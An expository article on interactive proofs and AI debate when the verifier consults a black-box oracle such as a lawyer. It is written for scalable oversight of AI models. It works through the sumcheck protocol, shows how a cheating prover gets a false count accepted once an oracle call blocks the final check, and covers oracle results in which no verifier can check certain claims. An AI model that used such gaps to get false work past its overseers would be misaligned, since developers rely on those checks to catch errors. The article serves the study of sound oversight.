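# Interactive proofs and debate when the verifier consults an oracle

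## Provers, verifiers and oracles

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a weak party, the verifier, checks a claim from a powerful party it has no reason to trust, the prover. Two groups of computer scientists independently proposed the idea in 1985 as a generalization of the ordinary written proof. Blockchains now use descendants of it to let one computer convince many others that it did a calculation correctly. More recently, researchers have tried to use the same theory to supervise AI systems, with the AI model as prover and a person or a weaker program as verifier. But the strongest classical theorems assume that someone has written out every step of the computation. Nobody can do that for much of what AI models do, because whether the work is right depends on how an expert would judge it.

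Legal drafting is the standard example. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) imagine a developer who trains a language model to write contracts. Misplaced commas have caused multimillion-dollar losses, they note, so the developer wants every passage to be right, and a passage is right if a lawyer judges it to be. Having a lawyer read the whole contract would be expensive for one label on one training example. Suppose the contract has 400 passages, the budget allows ten questions to the lawyer, and the model claims that all 400 passages are right. What else could the developer require from the model so that ten questions are enough to check this claim?

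*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of this problem, in which a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) adds a case without an expert, in which the model's output depends on a huge public dataset such as the web, and the checker wants to confirm the output while looking up only a few entries.

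### What the verifier can rely on

In the textbook definition, which Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, set out, the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. It can also toss coins that the prover doesn't see. Both parties receive the same input, they exchange messages, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol counts as an interactive proof if it meets two conditions:

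- Completeness: if the claim is true, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability above 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3, whatever strategy it follows.

The thresholds are a convention, since running the protocol many times and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error arbitrarily rare, and many protocols have perfect completeness anyway. It matters more that completeness concerns only the honest prover, while soundness must hold against every possible cheating strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet.

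Chang and colleagues use graphs, which are networks of points and lines, to illustrate how coin tosses help a verifier check a proof. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Proving that two graphs are isomorphic is easy, since the prover can present the relabelling. To prove that they are not, the prover seems to need to show that every possible relabelling fails. An interactive proof is much shorter. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy contains no information about the verifier's choice, so the prover can only guess. With n shuffled copies, a cheating prover guesses right every time with probability 1 in 2^n.

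An argument is a proof system whose soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, usually polynomial time. This weaker property is called computational soundness, while the soundness of proofs is called statistical. Goldreich (2018) notes in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* that all known arguments assume some problem is too hard to solve in practice, such as finding two inputs that a given hash function maps to the same short string. A prover that could solve the problem could cheat. In return, arguments tend to be much more efficient. It is an open question whether this trade-off is wise when the prover is an AI model of unknown ability. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, which if correct would give an unexpectedly fast attack on the elliptic-curve problem behind much of today's cryptography.

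### Four classes of problem

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by what it takes to settle them. The rest of the theory needs four of their classes.

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. An example is whether a group of people, some of whom get along, splits into compatible pairs with nobody left over.
- NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a short witness, a piece of extra information that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does this road map allow a round trip that visits every town exactly once?" is in NP, because the trip itself is the witness.
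- coNP is the mirror image, where every "no" has a short witness. "Is there *no* such round trip?" is in coNP. One trip refutes the claim, but it is hard to see what short document could establish it.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give perfect play in turn-limited Go as an example, and also counting the primes below 2^n: the program tests the numbers one after another and has to remember only where it is and the count so far.

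PSPACE contains the other three classes, and complexity theorists generally believe that all four are different. In an analogy for supervising AI, Irving and colleagues compare P to tasks that a person can demonstrate, and NP to tasks that a person can't do but can judge when someone else does them. A 400-page argument that no single reader can follow is like a problem in a class above NP.

### Computing with a black box

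An oracle is a function that a computation can query at single inputs, at unit cost, without seeing how the answers come about. The usual formal device is an oracle machine, an ordinary program with one extra facility. Mayr (2021), in *Oracles and relativization*, describes the mechanism, which comes down to four steps:

1. The machine M writes a query z on a separate tape.
2. It switches to a special query state.
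3. The answer O(z) replaces the query on the tape, and M pays one step for this, however hard the question was.
4. M carries on with the answer in hand, and may use it to choose its next query.

M^O is the machine M with its queries answered by the oracle O, and M^O(x) is its result on input x. Some papers instead write C^O, where C is a circuit, a wiring diagram of logical operations in which certain gates call the oracle. The difference won't matter here. M is an ordinary program that everyone can read, but O can only be queried. O might be a lookup table, a person, a function that no program can compute, or a random oracle, whose answers are chosen once by coin tosses and then kept fixed. For language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let O cover human judgment and any other black-box feedback the model gets, such as search results, camera images or replies from other software.

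In these terms, the contract check is a small program M. The input x is the contract's text. For each i from 1 to 400, M queries O with passage i and whatever context the lawyer needs to read it. O returns 1 if the lawyer would approve the passage and 0 if not. M outputs 1 if all 400 answers are 1, and the model's claim is that M^O(x) = 1. A more realistic M would let queries depend on earlier answers. It might first query how the lawyer understands the word "delivery" in clause 2, then include that reading in its query about clause 31. Researchers call such queries adaptive, and they make verification harder because a false answer early on changes which queries come later.

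Treating the oracle as a function is an idealization when the oracle is a lawyer, who may answer the same question differently at different times. In the basic model, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also handle an oracle with random answers.

The prover can also query O as often as it likes, even though the lawyer's time is scarce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a prover's query stands for the AI system's own prediction of what the lawyer would say, based on its training. Only the verifier's query stands for a phone call to the actual lawyer, so only the verifier's queries cost money. This setup assumes that a capable AI system predicts the lawyer well.

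### Results that hold whatever the oracle is

A result relativizes if it stays true when the computation under scrutiny, the verifier and all the provers are given access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. *Affine Relativization*, a paper on the limits of relativizing proof techniques, gives the intuition that such a result stays true when "computer" means a computer with an arbitrary black box attached.

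In the contract example, a protocol whose guarantee relativizes works for this lawyer, a different lawyer or a panel of judges, and the developer needs no theory of how any of them think. Guan and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute as holding that an interactive-proof result has to relativize to be of any use for AI safety. Read literally, that is too strong, because a theorem that covers only some oracles or some computations is still useful to a developer whose case it covers. Both Guan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues prove theorems with such conditions. But the requirement rightly implies that anyone who uses a result that fails for some oracles has to explain why the real oracle isn't one of them.

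Results that fail to relativize are also rare. In the 1990s, Fortnow reviewed nearly two decades of the field in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* and found that all its results relativized except some about interactive proofs.

### Counting the cost

Four quantities measure a protocol's efficiency: the honest prover's running time, the verifier's running time, the number of rounds of messages, and the number of queries the verifier makes to the oracle. Papers often count the total length of the messages too. For ordinary computations, researchers focus mostly on the two running times. With a human oracle, the number of queries matters most, because a minute of a lawyer's time costs far more than a second of computing. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the aim of the field as solving broad classes of problems with few queries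 to human judgment.

Succinct verification takes much less time and far fewer oracle queries than running the computation. In the contract example, asking the lawyer about 390 passages is less work than the full reading but still isn't succinct, whereas asking about ten is.

Two questions about verification are easy to confuse. The older one is whether a polynomial-time verifier can check a computation that would take exponentially long to run. The verifier isn't expected to run the computation itself, and there is no limit on how much computation the prover can do. Some early papers named the prover Merlin, after the magician.

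The newer question is whether a verifier can check a polynomial-length computation much faster than it could run the computation itself. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) studied this question in *Delegating Computation*, with outsourced computing in mind. For example, volunteers' home computers scan radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life, and the project's organizers want to confirm that the scan was done without repeating it. The prover in this setting is an ordinary computer, so it can't have unlimited computing power. Researchers call a protocol doubly efficient when the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the computation it is checking, typically in time close to the length of the input. When there is an oracle, Chen and colleagues also require that the number of queries the verifier makes grow more slowly than the number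 the computation makes.

The contract is an example of the newer question. A verifier that only has to run in polynomial time can make four hundred queries, so it can ask the lawyer about every passage and doesn't need the prover. A theorem about the older question therefore doesn't by itself reduce the number of pages the lawyer has to read.

### One prover or two

IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier. The most famous theorem about interactive proofs is that IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved by building on work of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. A verifier with a modest computer can therefore question a single untrusted prover and become confident about the outcome of a perfectly played game of Go, which it could never work out alone.

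Debate reaches the same class with two provers, who defend opposite answers before a verifier, here called the judge. The prover defending the correct answer, whether yes or no, wins with high probability against any opponent by playing honestly. The judge therefore gets the truth as long as that prover follows the honest strategy, an assumption that single-prover proofs don't need. Chen and colleagues regard this assumption as the most worrying thing about debate. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate for AI systems, had already said that it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They showed that, with optimal play, DEBATE = PSPACE, where DEBATE is the class of problems that a polynomial-time judge can settle this way.

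Without an oracle, a polynomial-time judge can settle the same problems with one prover as with two. An oracle can change this. DEBATE = PSPACE holds relative to every oracle, because the debaters can narrow down their disagreement without knowing how the oracle works. The proof of IP = PSPACE does not work for every oracle, because it rewrites the computation as polynomials and then needs the oracle's value at points where the oracle is undefined. The equality still holds for some oracles, such as one that solves PSPACE problems, but Chang and colleagues proved that it fails with probability 1 when coin tosses decide the oracle's answers.

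The equality for debate holds only if queries have polynomial length. A machine with polynomial memory can run for exponential time, and Fortnow notes that if the space on its query tape doesn't count as memory, it can write exponentially long queries, which no polynomial-time judge could read. Passages of a contract are easily short enough, but the theorem is still about the older question, and it allows the judge to ask the lawyer about all 400 passages.

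## How a single prover convinces a verifier, and where an oracle call stops the method

The proof of IP = PSPACE grew out of a protocol for counting. A logical formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. Suppose a prover claims that no assignment satisfies a certain formula with 100 variables. This is a coNP claim, and nobody knows a short proof that would rule out all 2^100 assignments.

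*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) showed that talking to a prover can settle such claims, which most theorists believed impossible until 1989. The method lets a prover establish an exact count, and "no satisfying assignment" means the count is zero. The paper's own protocol counts the ways to pair off N boys with N girls when only some pairs are allowed. Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, then found a version for formulas, which is easier to follow.

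### Turning a formula into a polynomial

The first step is arithmetization, which rewrites the formula as a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. These expressions give the same results as the logic when the variables are 0 or 1. The polynomial also has values at other numbers, such as 5 or 10, where the formula is undefined, and the protocol relies on those extra values.

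Take the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3). Its polynomial is

P(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x2 + x2x3).

P equals 1 on every satisfying assignment and 0 on the others, so the sum of P over all eight assignments is the number that satisfy the formula, which is 4. If x2 is true, x3 has to be true and x1 is free, which gives two assignments. If x2 is false, x1 has to be true and x3 is free, which gives two more.

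The protocol does its arithmetic in a finite field, here the numbers 0 to 96 with everything reduced modulo the prime 97. The prime has to be larger than any possible count, because otherwise a prover could get a wrong count accepted if it had the same remainder as the correct one. For 100 variables, a prime just above 2^100 is large enough, and a computer can easily work with its 31 digits.

### The sumcheck protocol

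The verifier could add up P over all assignments itself, but with 100 variables this would take forever. The sumcheck protocol spreads the sum over one round per variable. Goldwasser and colleagues set out the standard form, which goes as follows when the claimed total is K:

1. The prover leaves x1 as an unknown, adds up P over all 0/1 values of the other variables, and sends the resulting polynomial g1(x1) as a list of coefficients.
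2. The verifier checks that g1 has a low enough degree and that g1(0) + g1(1) = K. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random field element c1 and sends it to the prover. The prover now has to defend a new claim: with x1 fixed at c1, the sum over the remaining variables is g1(c1).
4. They do the same for x2, x3 and so on. After the last variable there is no sum left, only a claim about the value of P at a single point (c1, c2, ...). The verifier calculates that value itself and compares.

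In the example, suppose the prover honestly claims 4, and the verifier's random challenges turn out to be 5, 3 and 10.

| Round | Prover's message | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x1 + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | (5 − 4x2)(2 − x2) | 10 + 1 = 11 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 − 21x3 | 14 − 7 = 7 | 10 | −196, which is 95 mod 97 |

The prover gets the first message by summing P over the four settings of x2 and x3. When x2 = 0, P is x1 for both values of x3, which contributes 2x1. When x2 = 1, P is x3, which contributes 0 + 1. At the end, the verifier computes P(5, 3, 10) = (5 + 3 − 15)(1 − 3 + 30) = −7 · 28 = −196. This is also 95 modulo 97, so the verifier accepts.

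Now let the prover claim that the count is 5. It can't send 2x1 + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send a different polynomial, such as 3x1 + 1.

| Round | Cheating prover's message | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Next claim | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x1 + 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 | 16 | 11 |
| 2 | 4x2² − 8x2 + 10 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 3 | 22 | 7 |
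| 3 | 14 − 6x3 | 14 + 8 = 22 | 10 | −46, which is 51 mod 97 | 95 |

The prover passes every check along the way but ends up committed to P(5, 3, 10) = 51. The verifier calculates 95 and rejects.

### Why a false count almost never survives

Two different polynomials of degree at most d in one variable agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. A false polynomial therefore differs from the true one at almost every point, so a random challenge almost always turns one false claim into another. In the example, 3x1 + 1 and 2x1 + 1 agree only at 0. If the first challenge had been 0, the prover's next claim would have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on and the verifier would have accepted the false count.

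The degrees in x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 2 and 1, so the verifier accepts a false count with probability at most 1/97 + 2/97 + 1/97, or about 4%. For m variables, degree at most d in each, and a field F with |F| elements, the bound is md/|F|. A formula with 100 variables and 300 clauses has degree at most 300 in each variable, so with a prime above 2^100, the verifier accepts a false count with probability below 1 in 10^25.

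This bound holds for every prover, but it depends on the order of the messages. A prover who knew c1 in advance could send a false polynomial that agrees with the correct one at c1, so the verifier must receive each polynomial before it reveals the next challenge.

Without arithmetization, random checks would be useless here. Two formulas can differ on just one of 2^100 assignments, and a verifier trying assignments at random would almost never find it.

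### From counting to PSPACE

Counting doesn't yet cover questions such as who wins a game. "White can win" means White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a further move, and so on until White wins. Logicians write this as a formula with alternating quantifiers: there is an x1 such that for every x2 there is an x3, and so on. Every PSPACE problem translates into a formula of this kind.

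Arithmetization extends to the quantifiers. "For every x" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1. "There is an x" becomes a + b − ab, the expression for "or", where a and b are those two values. The prover can then remove one quantifier per round, much as in the sumcheck protocol, except that the verifier checks a product or an "or" instead of a sum.

Each quantifier multiplies two polynomials in the variables that are still free, so the degree can double each time. After 100 quantifiers, it could reach 2^100 times the original degree. The prover couldn't send that many coefficients, and the bound on the number of roots would be too large to be useful.

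The degree can be kept low because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so any positive power of x can be replaced by x without changing the value on 0s and 1s. As Lund and colleagues recount, Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables to the formula, and Shen later used an operator that reduces the degree directly. Shen's version needs extra rounds, in which the verifier checks that the prover carried out each reduction correctly. As before, the verifier finishes by evaluating the arithmetized formula at random field elements.

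This proves that every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof. The converse, that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, is easier to prove. A program with polynomial memory can go through all possible messages and coin tosses one at a time and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier.

### Replacing one clause by an oracle call

If we replace the example's second clause with an oracle call, the formula becomes (x1 or x2) and O(x2, x3). Each value of the pair (x2, x3) might stand for one of four questions that the developer could ask the lawyer. Suppose O returns the same values as the old clause, which are 1 on (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and 0 on (1,0). The count is then still 4. The prover knows all four answers, while the verifier knows only that it may query O.

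Fortnow uses formulas whose clauses may each contain one oracle call. With quantifiers in front, these formulas can express every problem that a polynomial-memory machine with the same oracle can solve, and translating a problem into such a formula doesn't require querying the oracle. A method that could handle these oracle calls would therefore prove IP = PSPACE for every oracle.

The first round goes through as before, since it only involves O at 0s and 1s. In the second round x2 becomes an unknown, so the prover needs a polynomial to stand in for O. The natural choice is the low-degree extension f(x2, x3) = 1 − x2 + x2x3, the only polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable that agrees with O on all four inputs. With this choice the prover's messages are the same as in the first table, and after the challenges 5, 3 and 10 it is left with the claim

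(5 + 3 − 15) · f(3, 10) = 95 modulo 97.

The verifier can work out the first factor, −7. For the second factor it needs the oracle's value at (3, 10), but the oracle is defined only on pairs of bits. In the original formula the clause was written out, so the verifier could substitute the numbers. With a human oracle, a question is a text stored as 0s and 1s, and no text has a 3 in place of a bit, so the verifier has no question to show the lawyer.

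The prover's side of the protocol still works, since a powerful enough prover can learn all of O's answers and calculate every sum. The verifier needs to query the oracle only once, at the end, but it can't make that query.

### Four attempts at a repair

**The prover could supply the missing value.** The cheating prover who claimed a count of 5 and ended up defending 51 then needs a number v for which −7v equals 51 modulo 97. It announces that the value at (3, 10) is 62, which passes the last check. The correct value is 28, but the verifier has no way of knowing this. This works for any false count unless the first factor is 0, which happens for about 1% of challenges. The cheating prover's chance of success therefore rises from at most 4% to about 99%.

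Asking the prover to prove the value it supplies for f(3, 10) only replaces one unknown value with another. The value is a weighted sum of O's four answers, so a second run of the sumcheck protocol could in principle establish it. But that run, like the first, ends with the verifier needing f at a new random point.

**Let the verifier calculate the value from ordinary queries.** This does work. The extension at (3, 10) is

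18 · O(0,0) − 20 · O(0,1) − 27 · O(1,0) + 30 · O(1,1),

which comes to 18 − 20 + 30 = 28. But all four answers matter. If O(1,0) were 1 instead of 0, the result would be 1 and not 28. For questions of m bits, the sum has 2^m terms, and at a random point in a large field nearly all their weights differ from zero. A question of about a dozen typed characters has roughly 100 bits, so the verifier would need around 2^100 queries to settle one value.

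Choosing random oracle answers at points with other field elements as coordinates, such as (3, 10), would not fix the protocol. These answers would almost certainly not fit a low-degree polynomial that matches the oracle on 0s and 1s. The final check would then fail even for an honest prover with a true claim, so the protocol would lose completeness as well. The extra values help only if they come from a low-degree extension of the oracle. In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson study such proof techniques by giving this kind of access to one of the two complexity classes being compared.

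Researchers disagreed about whether the algebra is to blame. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani pointed instead to local checkability, which means that a checker can verify the written record of an ordinary computation by looking at a few symbols at a time. A query to an oracle may be long, so a checker that handles only a few symbols can't write it down. Fortnow objects that this is a fault of the rule for making queries. If the checker may instead point to the place in the record where the query is written, local checking works with every oracle. He blames the algebra, and his evidence is that IP = PSPACE holds again for oracles that also give out the values of their own extensions. The worked example supports his view, since its queries are only two bits long and the protocol still gets stuck.

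### The doubly efficient protocol gets stuck at the same place

The protocols of Lund and colleagues and of Shamir need a prover with enormous computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even when these protocols are scaled down to easy computations, the honest prover still needs more than polynomial time. Their own protocol avoids this by checking the computation one layer at a time.

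They write the computation as a circuit of addition and multiplication gates, arranged in layers, with the output at the top and the input at the bottom. Each gate takes its two inputs from the layer below. On a given input, every layer is a list of numbers, one per gate, and this list has a low-degree extension. The protocol then moves down the circuit:

1. The prover states the output, which amounts to a claim about one point in the extension of the top layer.
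2. The value at that point is a weighted sum over the gates in the layer, and each gate is a sum or product of two gates in the layer below. The two parties run the sumcheck protocol on this sum.
3. The sumcheck leaves the verifier needing the extension of the layer below at two points. A short exchange reduces these to one. For example, the prover can send the polynomial along the line through both points, and the verifier picks a random point on the line. Lund and colleagues had used this device in their original protocol.
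4. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, where the verifier calculates the extension itself.

The verifier doesn't have time to read the whole circuit either. It needs only the values, again at random field points, that encode which gates are connected. For circuits with a short, regular description, it can compute these values by itself or with the prover's help. For an input of length n and a circuit with S gates and d layers, the verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S, and the honest prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier saves a lot of time when the circuit is much wider than it is deep, as in computations that can be split among many processors. In a single run, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability up to 1/2. Chen and colleagues note that σ parallel runs reduce this bound to 2^−σ without adding rounds.

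The contract check needs one oracle call for each of the 400 passages, followed by multiplications that combine the 400 answers into one. The multiplications take only nine layers, because each layer halves the number of values. The protocol handles these layers without difficulty and ends with a claim about the value of the extension of the list of answers at a single random point. If the lawyer would approve every passage, all the answers are 1. With 1s also filling any unused places in the list, the extension is 1 everywhere, so the honest prover's last claim is that the value is 1.

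But a prover hiding one bad passage can send exactly the same messages and make the same last claim, even though the true value would then almost certainly not be 1. To detect this, the verifier has to calculate the extension of the answers at that point, which requires all 400 answers. Goldwasser and colleagues can let the verifier read the whole input because reading it takes little work in their setting. Here the bottom layer consists of the lawyer's answers, so reading it requires 400 consultations.

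The problem takes its other form when the oracle call is in the middle of a circuit. An oracle gate is neither an addition nor a multiplication, and replacing it with a small circuit of such gates requires knowing how the oracle works. To continue the sumcheck through that layer, the prover has to replace the gate with the extension of O, and the verifier then needs the value of O at inputs that aren't bits, as it did at (3, 10). The protocol still works on parts of the circuit without oracle calls, and Chen and colleagues use it there.

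### A broken protocol is not a disproof

These failures concern known protocols and don't prove the theorems false in the presence of an oracle. Another protocol might avoid polynomials altogether, as the one for non-isomorphic graphs does. A theorem can also remain true for some oracles even though its usual proof fails. For example, IP = PSPACE still holds with an oracle that solves PSPACE problems, because the verifier can query the oracle and ignore the prover. Proving that no single-prover protocol works for a given oracle requires a separate argument about how little of the oracle a verifier gets to see.

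## Oracles for which no single-prover protocol exists

Complexity theorists learned how to prove impossibility results about oracles before interactive proofs existed, while trying to find out whether P equals NP. In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay built one oracle that makes the two classes equal and another that makes them differ.

### The relativization barrier

With an oracle that solves PSPACE problems, P and NP both equal PSPACE. A polynomial-time program can answer any PSPACE question with one query to the oracle. NP with this oracle doesn't go beyond PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can try all the witnesses one after another and compute the oracle's answers itself.

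An oracle for which P and NP differ can be built from a set A of bit strings. The oracle returns 1 on strings in A and 0 on all others. The question "does A contain an n-bit string?" is in NP, because any such string is a witness that one query confirms. A program without a witness can only try strings. For n = 40 there are 2^40 of them, or about 1.1 trillion, so a program that makes a million queries and always gets 0 has ruled out less than one in a million. If it then answers "no", we can make it wrong by putting an unqueried 40-bit string into A, and if it answers "yes", by leaving A without any. Doing this to every polynomial-time program in turn, at different lengths, puts the question outside P relative to A.

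A relativizing proof holds for every oracle. Since one oracle makes P and NP equal and another separates them, no relativizing proof can settle whether P equals NP. Fortnow (1989) explains in *Complexity-Theoretic Aspects of Interactive Proof Systems* that this relativization barrier covers the techniques complexity theorists had inherited from computability theory.

The barrier doesn't show that P versus NP is unanswerable, or which answer is right. Some researchers speculated early on that the axioms of set theory might not settle the question, but Fortnow reports that most gave up this view for lack of evidence. John Hopcroft, quoted by Chang and colleagues, observed in 1984 that nobody had ever solved a problem with two conflicting oracle results. The proof that IP = PSPACE solved such a problem about five years later. According to Fortnow, the barrier even helped researchers reach this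 result. In 1989 Noam Nisan found a multi-prover protocol for a problem with a known oracle result against it, so his proof had to contain something that doesn't relativize. Lund, Fortnow and Karloff analysed the proof and developed its technique into the first single-prover protocol of this kind.

Oracle results apply more directly to checking a contract with a lawyer's help than to P versus NP. The real P versus NP question involves no oracle, so Baker, Gill and Solovay's sets only show researchers which proofs not to try. The contract check does call a black box, so if some oracle admits no protocol, nobody can promise a protocol that works for every oracle.

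### "No 40-bit string belongs to A"

In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (1988), Sipser and Fortnow constructed an oracle A for which no single-prover protocol can prove the claim "no n-bit string belongs to A". This is a coNP claim because a single n-bit string in A refutes it. The argument below follows the proof by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, which instead uses the claim that every n-bit string belongs to A.

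Take n = 40 and a verifier V that never makes more than a million queries.

1. Suppose A contains no 40-bit strings. The claim is true, so the honest prover gets V to accept with probability above 2/3.
2. For each 40-bit string, consider the probability that V queries it during this conversation. These probabilities add up to at most a million, because V makes at most a million queries. With 1.1 trillion strings to share them, some string z has a probability of at most about 9 in 10 million.
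3. Put z into A and change nothing else. The claim is now false.
4. A cheating prover sends the messages that the honest prover would have sent if A were still empty. Unless V queries z, it gets the same messages and the same oracle answers as before. It therefore accepts with probability above 2/3 minus 9 in 10 million, although soundness allows at most 1/3.

The proof assumes nothing about how V works. V may keep its coin tosses secret, let each query depend on earlier answers, and interact with the prover for as many rounds as its running time allows. So every protocol within this query limit fails, not only the sumcheck protocol.

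To resist this attack, V would have to query each string with probability above 1/3, which takes about 370 billion queries on average. Without a prover, V could query all 1.1 trillion strings. So the prover reduces the number of queries by at most a factor of three, and only because the definition allows so much error. If both kinds of error had to stay below 1%, V would have to query each string with probability above 98%.

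The prover cannot show that A contains no 40-bit string by naming one string for V to check. If A did contain a 40-bit string, a prover could name it and V could check it with one query. In a debate, the opposing prover would name it.

### One oracle that defeats every verifier

So far the argument defeats one verifier. Another verifier might have z written into its program and query z first. To show that a single oracle defeats every verifier, the proof uses diagonalization, which handles the verifiers one at a time and gives each its own string length.

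Every verifier is a finite program, so it is possible to number them V1, V2, V3 and so on, with Vi limited to n^i steps. The input is the number n, written as a row of n ones so that its length is n. Every polynomial-time verifier appears somewhere on this list. Starting from an empty A, stage i of the construction does the following:

1. Choose a length N that is greater than the length of any string the earlier stages dealt with, and large enough that N^i is less than a third of 2^N. For i = 10, a length of 61 already satisfies the second condition.
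2. With no N-bit strings in A, determine whether any prover can get Vi to accept with probability above 2/3. If none can, Vi fails to accept a true claim, so leave A as it is.
3. If some prover can, add an N-bit string that Vi queries with probability below 1/3. Vi now accepts a false claim too often.
4. Fix the status of every other string that Vi could query on this input, so that no later stage can change the result.

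A suitable length always exists, because 2^N eventually outgrows any fixed power of N. After all the stages, every verifier on the list gets the claim wrong for at least one length. A program with polynomial memory can still decide the claim by trying all the strings, so IP and PSPACE differ for this oracle.

Fortnow recalls that he and Sipser built their oracle in 1986 and then conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. Three years later, he and his co-authors proved that every coNP problem has one, using the counting protocol, which needs an explicit formula. The failed conjecture shows that it is risky to draw conclusions about ordinary computations from an oracle result.

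### More provers on the same side

Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson proposed a stronger kind of protocol in 1988, with several provers who can't communicate with each other once it begins. Fortnow and colleagues compare the provers to two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Lying is harder because the verifier can check their answers against each other. This is a big advantage for ordinary computations, where Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that two separated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, the class of problems whose witnesses may be exponentially long.

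But extra provers don't help with the claim about A. Fortnow and colleagues first showed that a group of separated provers is equivalent to a book of answers written before the questioning starts. Unlike a single prover, a book can't adapt its later answers to earlier questions. To replace the book with provers, the verifier puts each question to many provers, in a random order, and rejects unless they agree. If it accepts, their answers almost certainly match the fixed book in which each entry is the majority's answer.

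The earlier argument then works with the book in place of the prover. Take a book that convinces the verifier when A has no n-bit strings, find a string that the verifier rarely queries, and add it to A. The same book still convinces the verifier that A has no n-bit strings, which is now false. So there is an oracle for which some coNP problems have no multi-prover protocol.

Fortnow later called this result's rule for giving the verifier access to the oracle almost certainly the wrong one. A book of answers can be exponentially long, so it can describe exponentially long strings in A, which a polynomial-time verifier has no time to query. But he noted that a small change to the proof gives an oracle for which the provers still fail even if the verifier can query such strings.

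The protocol therefore gains nothing here from having more provers, as long as they all want the same verdict.

### When coin tosses choose the oracle

One fair objection is that these oracles are contrived. The construction adds strings to A that are chosen so that particular verifiers won't query them, and nobody has reason to think that a lawyer's judgments are arranged like that. Chang and colleagues answer part of this objection by using a random oracle.

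The proof uses the claim that the number of n-bit strings in A is odd, which a program with polynomial memory can check by counting. The claim "no n-bit string belongs to A" would not work here, because about half of all strings belong to A and the claim is almost always false. To see why a verifier can't check whether the number is odd, choose a string z that the verifier rarely queries, and pair each oracle with the one that differs from it only at z. One oracle in each pair has an odd count and the other an even count. If the verifier correctly accepts the odd one with probability above 2/3, then by the earlier argument it accepts the even one with probability above 1/3, which violates soundness. So the verifier fails on at least one oracle in almost every pair.

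At a large enough length, the verifier is therefore right for at most 2/3 of all oracles. (The true fraction is at most about half, but 2/3 is enough for the proof.) The same bound applies at each of an infinite series of much greater lengths, whatever happened at the shorter ones. The chance of being right at 20 of these lengths is at most (2/3)^20, or about 3 in 10,000, and the chance of being right at all of them is zero. Since the list of verifiers is countable, the chance that any of them succeeds is also zero.

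Parity is probably harder than coNP, so the paper also gives a coNP claim. For n = 40, the claim concerns 2^20 separate blocks of 20 strings each. A block is full if all 20 of its strings belong to A, which happens with probability 1 in 2^20, so there is one full block on average and none in about 37% of cases. The claim is that no block is full. One full block refutes it, and the verifier can confirm that the block is full with 20 queries. If no block is full and the verifier makes 10,000 queries, it has less than a 1% chance of querying any string in a typical block. Adding that block's missing strings to A makes the claim false, but the verifier rarely detects the change. Chang and colleagues used this to prove that coNP isn't contained in IP, with probability 1 over the oracle. They state that the random-oracle separation extends to several cooperating provers.

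These results refuted the popular random oracle hypothesis, which Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed in 1981. In essence, it holds that a relationship between complexity classes that is true for almost all oracles is also true without an oracle. Bennett and Gill had proved that P and NP differ with probability 1 for a random oracle, so the hypothesis would have implied that P and NP also differ without one. But IP differs from PSPACE for almost all oracles, while the two are equal without an oracle. Others had already found counterexamples, some of which relied on rather artificial classes. Two groups independently found this more natural one in 1990 and published it together in 1994.

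Fortnow thinks nobody should have believed the hypothesis. Someone who chooses a problem after seeing a random set can choose one that exploits the enormous amount of information in the set, while an ordinary computation has nothing comparable to exploit.

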